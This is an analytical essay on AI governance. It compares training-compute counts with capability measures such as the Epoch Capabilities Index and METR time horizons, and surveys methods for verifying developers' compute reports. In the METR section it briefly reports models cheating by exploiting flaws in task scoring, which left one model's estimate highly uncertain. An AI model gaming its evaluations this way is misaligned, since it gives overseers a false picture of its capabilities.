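MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models from the final runs lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the company's total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute it bought from others, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent.

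If DeepSeek's final run made up a similar share of its spending, between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent, the whole V3 project would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. Leaving out the experiments would then matter far more than leaving out the teacher model.

These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of operations is probably higher. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10 per cent of spending would account for 18 per cent of operations. Company totals also include research for future models and the generation of synthetic data, some of which the Commission already counts. The totals show that work outside the final run is large, but they don't give a whole-project figure for any particular model.

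### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The two ways of counting can show opposite trends in compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, the first such fall between successive GPT models. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

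Epoch AI attributes the fall to better post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had. It used a smaller model instead, which still beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search.

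A model-only count therefore shows compute falling while capability rose, and a whole-project count probably shows both rising. This is only weak support for the whole-project count, because the $9 billion was a projection for the entire company, and OpenAI's spending might have grown just as fast if GPT-5 had turned out badly. Better methods also explain why a smaller final run produced a better model, whether or not the experiments behind those methods are counted.

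Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier pattern and probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. So GPT-5 may be a temporary dip in the model-only series. Measuring growth from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would show a decline, while measuring from GPT-5 onward would show unusually fast growth.

### Shared research and the cost of records

Research is hard to assign to a particular model. An experiment in 2025 might improve three models released in 2026, and adding its full compute to each model's total would count it three times. Casper and colleagues accept that a company's research projects are never completely separate and that some ambiguity is unavoidable. They propose that developers explain in the itemised report how they divided the compute.

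In the invented project, the model's total is 19.2 units if none of the 9 units of experiments are counted, 22.2 if they are split equally among three models, and 28.2 if all of them are counted. All three totals are well above the threshold, so a regulator wouldn't need to decide how to divide the experiments for this project. Growth figures are more sensitive to that choice, because a developer could raise its reported compute by almost half only by changing how it divides shared research.

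Reporting compute by company would avoid having to divide it among models. Casper and colleagues mention that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models, though they don't work out how. A company's annual research and development compute would suit a report on how fast the industry is growing, but it would be less useful for deciding which model needs testing.

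Keeping records also costs money, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge the burden on developers. The total shouldn't be hard to produce, since MiniMax and Z.ai both did so for their stock market listings. Sorting thousands of small experiments by purpose would take much more work, though a regulator could reduce that work by letting developers report all experiments below a certain size as one item. Casper and colleagues also warn that sharing sensitive information with the regulator would create a security risk. A detailed list of what a company tried, and how much it spent on each attempt, would be valuable to its competitors.

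### Which count predicts capability better

A broad count could be harder to manipulate but a worse guide to what a model can do. Leading companies have to test many ideas that fail, while those behind them can read published papers, study the leaders' models or train on their outputs. Two companies could build equally capable models with very different totals for the whole project. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the share each company spent on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits the pattern, as does Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have data on only three companies, with wide margins of error.

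The narrow count can also rank models incorrectly. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 but performed significantly worse, and attributes the difference to V3's better design. Nobody has published whole-project totals for both models, so it is unknown whether the broad count would have ranked them correctly.

To settle the question, researchers would need itemised compute figures, in FLOP, for several dozen models from different developers, with one rule for dividing shared research compute among models. They would also need scores for all the models on the same independent tests. They could then fit capability against the logarithm of each compute count, allowing for release date because newer methods get more from the same compute, and see which count better predicts the scores of models left out of the fit.

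The ratio between the two counts would have to vary across the models in the sample. If every whole-project total were five times the model-only total, the logarithms would differ by a constant and both counts would predict equally well. The three companies' spending figures imply ratios from about 4 to 10. A difference of that size would be hard to detect among models whose compute spans many powers of ten, so the useful comparisons are between models with similar final runs.

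An experiment could test the teacher's contribution. Researchers would train several teachers with different amounts of compute, have each generate the same quantity of data, and train identical students on each teacher's data. The model-only count would be the same for every student. If students of the teachers trained with more compute scored consistently higher, counting the teacher's compute would give regulators information about capability that the model-only count omits.

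## The case for reporting capability as well as compute

The model-only and whole-project counts both measure what goes into a model. Neither count rises if a developer learns to get more capability out of each operation, or if a model improves after training ends. Some researchers therefore want reports to include measured capability as well as compute, though few of them would drop the compute figure.

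Reporting compute alone would miss GPT-5's gain in capability over GPT-4.5. GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to a table Epoch AI compiled from data up to December 2025. The top of GPT-4.5's error range, 139, is still more than ten points below GPT-5's score.

### Hooker's critique of thresholds

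An early statement of this view was *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, July 2024). At the time, no deployed model met the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, and only a handful would have met the European threshold of 10²⁵. Hooker found no justification for either number in the policies themselves.

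She lists several ways to improve a model without increasing the number of operations used to train it. Removing duplicates and poor examples from the training data lets a developer train on fewer tokens. With retrieval, a program looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the input, so the model can use facts that weren't in its training data. A longer input limit lets the user supply whole books. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes extra operations, but only after training.

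Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes 14 to 26 months.

Hooker also points to small models that beat much larger ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the average of the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as many tokens. Some of the small models' gains may come from longer training, which a compute count includes.

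She also objects that two models can have the same operation count even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A product can also pass work through a series of models that are each below the threshold, although the whole system is more capable than any of them.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so moves with wages. Such a rule would not go out of date. But it would select some models every year even if none were dangerous, and developers would find it as hard to plan for as a threshold tied to the largest training run.

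Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They answer much of the essay by arguing for compute as a first filter, but they don't address the possibility that dangerous models will increasingly fall below the threshold.

### Training that yields more per operation

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with staff from Google DeepMind, gives newer evidence. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took nearly all the compute, and larger runs reliably produced better models.

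Reasoning training weakened that link. The developer gives problems to a pre-trained model, lets it write out long attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and a relatively small amount of further training teaches it to apply that knowledge over many steps.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, an increase that takes under a month at the usual fourfold annual growth rate. It believes spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

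Both the base model and the compute figure are Epoch AI's best guesses. The comparison also mixes two causes, because o1-high had extra training and uses more computation on each question.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this training used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. DeepSeek's published chip-hours suggest only about 4 per cent, which would make it a stronger example of a large capability gain from little added compute.

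According to Epoch AI, reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Starting at 10 per cent of pre-training compute, reasoning compute needs only one more tenfold increase to roughly match it. After that, it can't grow much faster than the developer's whole budget. Totals that include post-training will then reflect most of its growth, but they will still count an operation in reasoning training the same as one in pre-training.

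Epoch AI's second issue is compute used outside the main training run, such as for training teacher and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Counting compute across the whole project can address this issue, because the count would include the teacher. It can't address Epoch AI's third issue, which is that a model's capabilities also depend on its tools and the compute it uses when running. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to tools and databases, with no further training.

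### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) develop this third issue in their position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They describe three main kinds of capability gain that don't change the base model.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model answers. A model can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and choose the best. Suppose it solves a programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, with no change in training compute.

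Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Extra inference compute threatens any threshold set in training compute, because users could use it to raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this argument but also describes a limit. A model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because its performance reaches a plateau that only further research can raise. The paper also considers adding inference to the threshold, but the total would then depend on how people use the model, which the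 developer can't know in advance.

*Systems gain* comes from the software around a model, such as search tools, carefully designed instructions, or a program that divides work among several copies. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. This software is cheap compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy it once its design is public.

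*Asset gain* comes from something the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training would have. They concede that the gain from truly restricted assets is very hard to estimate because outsiders can't test it.

They also answer the objection that the base model still limits what tools and extra inference can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They accept that the highest capabilities may remain limited to such models, but expect tools and extra inference to give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

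Their argument also counts against capability scores. A developer that tests a model before release, with its own tools and budget, will miss whatever users later add. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. The answer is more useful than a single best score, but it requires more tests and soon becomes outdated.

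### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI puts models that took different tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes.

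| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. The method relies on different models having been tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark link the easy benchmark to the hard one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Overview* now puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

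The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The reasoning setting can matter too, since Epoch AI says in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that the second anchor is GPT-5 on medium, but the later table lists GPT-5 on high at 150.

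Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The index fixes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points, so if new tests suggest that GPT-5 is further ahead than researchers thought, the other gaps tend to shrink. Anyone measuring growth should therefore take both scores from the same edition.

### What the index can't do

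Saturated benchmarks make the estimates less certain, because the curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 100 per cent. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a one-point error in a score shifts the implied capability by about 0.2 ECI points near 50 per cent and by about 2.4 near 98 per cent. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent after adjustment, and it publishes a range that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability.

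These ranges can be wide. In the December 2025 table, GPT-4 scores 125.8 with a range from 114.6 to 132.7, almost as wide as the gap between the anchors. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 and GPT-5.2 scores 152, but their ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The anchors have no range because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model to address this problem. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A regulator worried about hacking would learn more from the cybersecurity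 index, since a highly specialised model can have a low general score.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without adding any questions. Developers can also optimise for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

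### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, takes its scale from human working time. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β is the slope of the curve. This is the same kind of curve as the ECI's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.

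The 80 per cent horizon is the task length on the same curve at which the model succeeds four times out of five, and it is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the 80 per cent horizon is about 2.3 doublings shorter, at 48 minutes. A flatter curve would put the two horizons further apart, so the 50 per cent figure alone gives little information about reliability.

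Capability scores and time horizons largely agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on held-out models. The scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

This agreement doesn't prove that either measure captures capability in general. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical scales. It also argues that there is no good reason to call either the nearly straight line or the exponential curve the true shape.

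To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The strongest models now succeed at most of METR's tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A model may also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring to pass a task without doing the work. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. That range spans about 4.6 doublings. If 5 ECI points still matched one doubling, it would equal about 23 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When a model is near the limit of what the tasks can measure, its results on a few long tasks can shift the whole curve, so the scoring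 of cheating matters far more than it would for a weaker model.

### What a capability figure needs beside it

These limits suggest what a developer or tester would have to publish for other people to interpret a score:

- the exact model version and its reasoning setting
- the tools, the number of attempts and the inference budget
- the benchmarks or tasks, with individual scores where possible
- the error range and, for an index, the edition
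- the success rate, for a time horizon
- the treatment of cheating, with the result under each scoring rule if they differ much

This is at least as much documentation as the compute rules require. It would let readers tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a more generous test.

### The reply from those who keep compute

Compute still has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training. Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests from the first filter because developers can't run them that early, though they regard them as a better guide to risk. They make the same judgement about effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for algorithmic efficiency.

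A compute total also doesn't depend on a choice of tests. Nobody has to decide whether programming should count for more than mathematics, and the figure for an old model doesn't change when a new benchmark appears. The choice of counting rule can change a total severalfold, but a regulator can fix the rule once and apply it for years, whereas benchmarks need replacing as models master them.

Compute still predicts capability fairly well while the training method stays the same. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. On today's ECI scale, their results imply that ten times as much compute adds roughly 7 to 11 points, depending on the generation. The evidence is thin, with only four models per generation, and it doesn't apply when developers change their methods.

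*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can run good evaluations themselves. It considers mistakes minor if a threshold only requires registration. This holds for harmless models above the threshold, which would just be registered unnecessarily, but dangerous models below it would go unregistered.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear where spending on compute is highest, and Goemans and colleagues want to add to model-level rules, not replace them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different functions and can't replace one another.

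Google DeepMind has ties to much of the work on capability. It employs most of the people who wrote the non-model gains paper, its staff helped write Epoch AI's three issues, and it funded the research by Ho and colleagues. A company subject to compute thresholds may benefit if regulators lose confidence in them, though most of the evidence comes from public test results that others can check.

### What would decide between them

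The most useful way to test a compute threshold as a first filter would be to count the models it misses. Of the models that reach a set score on independent tests of a dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, researchers could count how many were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If almost none were, the filter would be working, even if compute predicts ordinary benchmark scores badly. If the share rose each year, regulators would need another way to find those models.

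A second study would test how far inference and tools can make up for a smaller training run. Researchers would give the same tools to several base models on both sides of a training-compute threshold and raise the inference budget in steps. If the smaller models levelled off well below the larger ones, training compute would still limit what users could achieve. If they caught up at a cost that many users could afford, the threshold couldn't separate the two groups by capability.

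A capability measure needs to be tested before a regulator uses it as a legal cut-off. Epoch AI could refit its index many times, leaving out a few benchmarks each time, and publish how often a model near the cut-off crossed it. An index that failed this test might still show progress over several years, because the gaps between models released years apart are much larger than those between current competing models.

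Developers could also record a forecast of each model's scores before training and publish it afterwards alongside the results. Accurate forecasts would remove much of the advantage compute has because it can be estimated before training. Hooker doubts that accurate forecasts are possible in general, but she cites research in which performance at writing code followed a fairly predictable curve as compute grew by ten orders of magnitude. Performance on other skills has been much more erratic.

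Every test except the benchmark one needs reliable compute figures for the leading models. Developers would have to supply these, because for o1-high, Epoch AI had to guess both the base model and how much compute its reasoning training used.

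## The case for figures that outsiders can verify

A developer can follow any of these counting rules and still report the wrong number. Some researchers therefore treat a self-reported total as a claim that someone else has to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, says that self-reporting can't replace external oversight.

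Confirming the figure for a declared run and finding undeclared runs are separate problems, and solving one does little to solve the other. An auditor could confirm the figure for every declared run without learning that the company had trained a second model in another building.

Misstated figures and missing runs both distort reported growth. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year. If it declares all of its compute in the first year but only half in the second, its reported compute only doubles.

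### Estimates from public facts

The easiest check uses press reports, company announcements and whatever the developer has published about the model. It needs no special access, and Epoch AI already makes estimates this way for its public database. Their accuracy depends on how many of the inputs are public.

Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, and they say that large runs usually last two to four months. If utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, the hardware formula gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This sixfold range includes the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Knowing the exact duration would narrow the range to threefold.

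An error of this size can exceed the growth over a short baseline. If an outsider estimates that compute grew fourfold between two models a year apart, and each model's estimate has a sixfold range centred on the reported figure, the true change could be anything from a fall of a third to 24-fold growth.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, because scaling laws relate compute to performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 also performs unusually well for its compute, so an unusual score doesn't show that the reported figure is wrong.

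### Comparing a developer's own estimates

A regulator can learn more by asking the developer for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. The estimates use different inputs, so an error in one set of records should make them disagree. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both. They accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance.

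Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The table compares that declaration with two possible sets of hardware records, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the design | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips and duration | 20,000 H100s for 80 days | 10,000 H100s for 40 days |
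| Estimate from the hardware | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware estimate ÷ design estimate | 11 | 2.8 |
| Utilisation at which the two would agree | 3.5% | 14% |

With the larger cluster, the estimates agree only if more than 96 per cent of the chips' capacity went unused. That is far outside the normal range, so the regulator would ask for an explanation. The explanation could be innocent. For example, the developer may have run other jobs on the same chips, or counted its training text once when the model read it several times.

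The smaller cluster is the harder case. The ratio between its two estimates is 2.8, which is larger than usual for estimates made in good faith but well below ten. The two estimates also fall on opposite sides of the European threshold, so the tenfold test would miss the disagreements that matter most for a model near that threshold. A regulator could ask for detailed records whenever the ratio exceeds two, and presume that something is wrong only when it reaches ten.

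Energy use gives a third estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so the smaller cluster should use about 9.6 million kilowatt-hours in 40 days. An electricity bill close to that would support the chip records, and the token count would be the next figure to check.

Regulators could introduce this check quickly, since developers of this size already track what their chips are doing. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster, because something fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips and individual logs would be unwieldy. However, all the figures come from the same company. Comparing them can expose mistakes and careless reporting, but Erben and colleagues concede that it can't detect deliberate fraud.

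### Records held by cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which keep their own records for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use these records to check what developers report. It concludes that a provider could probably determine what type of work a customer ran and how much compute it used, without seeing the customer's code or data. The records wouldn't show which data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

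A provider can start with the hardware to identify a large training run. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model. Software classifiers can refine this judgement using power draw, network traffic and activity inside the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

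Even a classifier that correctly labels 95 per cent of large training runs and 95 per cent of other jobs would produce many false alarms, because most jobs aren't large training runs. If 50 of 1,000 jobs were large training runs, it would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950 jobs. Half of its alarms would be false, so a provider would still need to check each one.

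Measuring the amount of compute is simpler, but the result is usually an upper bound. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and each chip's peak speed gives the most a customer could have computed. Someone who rented 2,000 H100s for 25 days can't have exceeded 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on them, even in a fast 8-bit format with perfect utilisation. The provider's records would therefore confirm that this rental stayed below the European threshold. For a much larger rental, they would show only that the customer could have exceeded it.

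Ansari rates billing records as deployable now. Access is the main obstacle. Each provider sees only its own machines, some developers own their data centres, and others have close ties to the company that rents them chips. Erben and colleagues add that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would need help from other governments. They suggest that, in the meantime, developers voluntarily ask their provider for the records and submit them as proof.

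### Counters and signed reports from the chips

A chip that counted its own operations would remove the need to guess utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, according to Ansari. These could help a cooperative developer document its compute, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they offer little protection against tampering.

In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a stronger design. A separate processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows any tampering, monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. The processor then signs its findings with a secret key that never leaves the device, a process called attestation. An auditor can verify the signature and learn the result without seeing the model or its data.

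Manufacturers could build the processor into new chips or attach it to existing ones. They could also change the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, or add monitoring software to the computers that manage the chips. Software and firmware are the quickest to deploy but depend on the limited security already in the hardware. Building the processor into new chips is the most secure option but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years for new designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work.

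Signed reports are only as reliable as the hardware that produces them. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, calls attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because researchers have found weaknesses in AI systems that run on protected hardware.

An accurate counter would also count more than the narrower rules require. It would include recomputation, failed experiments and everything else the chip did, much of which the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude. The developer would still need records that assign each block of operations to a purpose, and someone would have to check those records. A whole-project count would need fewer such adjustments.

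### Re-running samples of the training

Training is a calculation, so another party can repeat part of it and compare the results. Shavit (2023) proposed a verification scheme based on this. Chips would log their activity, and authorities would track them through the supply chain. Inspectors would read the logs regularly and could then re-run some of the declared work.

*SciCheck* (2026) gives a detailed procedure for the re-running:

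1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the model's state at the start, a list of the data used and the parameters at the end.
2. At the end of each full pass through the data, it computes a hash of these files and publishes it. A hash is a short string that changes if any part of a file changes, so the developer can't alter the files later without detection.
3. A random draw, made only after publication, selects the segments to check.
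4. The verifier loads the saved starting state, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the parameters the developer saved.

Sampling reduces the amount of training a verifier has to repeat. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 5 per cent of segments false, 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating 0.6 per cent of the training. With only 1 per cent false, 60 checks give a 45 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 checks.

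The repeated result rarely matches the original exactly, even when the developer is honest. Computers round each number, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how the chips schedule their work. *SciCheck* therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. *OVIG* compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the parameters, and sets its tolerance from the variation seen in honest runs. Both methods can produce false accusations if the tolerance is too tight or miss real discrepancies if it is too loose.

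Storage is another difficulty. *SciCheck* lets the developer delete the unselected files after each pass through the data. That works well when training makes many passes, but the developer of a language model trained on most of its text only once would have to keep files for nearly the whole run. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each saved copy of the parameters takes about 810 gigabytes.

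Re-running also requires the developer's parameters, data and code, which are its most sensitive assets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes keeping all of them inside the monitored data centre. Network taps would record the traffic between chips, and the verifier would receive only hashes of it. The verifier would later select random samples to re-run on isolated machines at the site, which would release only an answer in an agreed format. Cankaya aims for a system that operators could install on existing hardware within weeks or months, but so far it is only a design, which he has published to invite criticism.

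### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to show that a particular training program, run on particular data, produced a given model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The method turns the calculation into equations that hold only if the computer carried out each step correctly. The verifier can then check the equations, with a negligible chance of error, without seeing the parameters or data.

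*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing such a proof for a whole training run with existing methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. For a $100 million run, that would be $50 trillion. Existing systems also replace a chip's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

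*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only random samples of a training run. Before the run starts, the developer publishes hashes of its data, design and initial parameters. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while network taps independently record traffic between the machines. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it on its own chips. A proof program checks that the values match the published hashes and that a random selection of the operations is correct, and the auditor sees only the proof.

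They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that, 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, comes from making the chips produce exactly repeatable results. Computing the hashes adds 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, and storage adds less than 0.1 per cent.

The contrast with 500,000 is smaller than it looks. The new estimate covers the developer's extra work during training but not the work of generating the proofs. The figure for repeatable results comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, far smaller than a frontier run. One common way of splitting a large model across chips would add much more overhead until somebody writes new software for it.

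Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. Their design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, which excludes many current frontier models.

### Finding undeclared runs

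Repeating a declared training run or checking a proof of it can show that the run took place as stated, but not that it was the only one. To rule out undeclared runs, a regulator needs to know who controls large numbers of chips and what those chips were doing.

Cloud providers can help by identifying their largest customers, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. They could add up each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator as the total approaches a set level. For privately owned chips, Erben and colleagues suggest a register of large clusters, built from company announcements, mandatory reports and chip sales. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches the European threshold of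 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so a register meant to enforce that threshold would have to include much smaller clusters.

Public information reveals much more about who owns frontier AI chips than about where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the facilities that house about 15 per cent, though it looked only for large ones. Of the chips it couldn't trace to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners.

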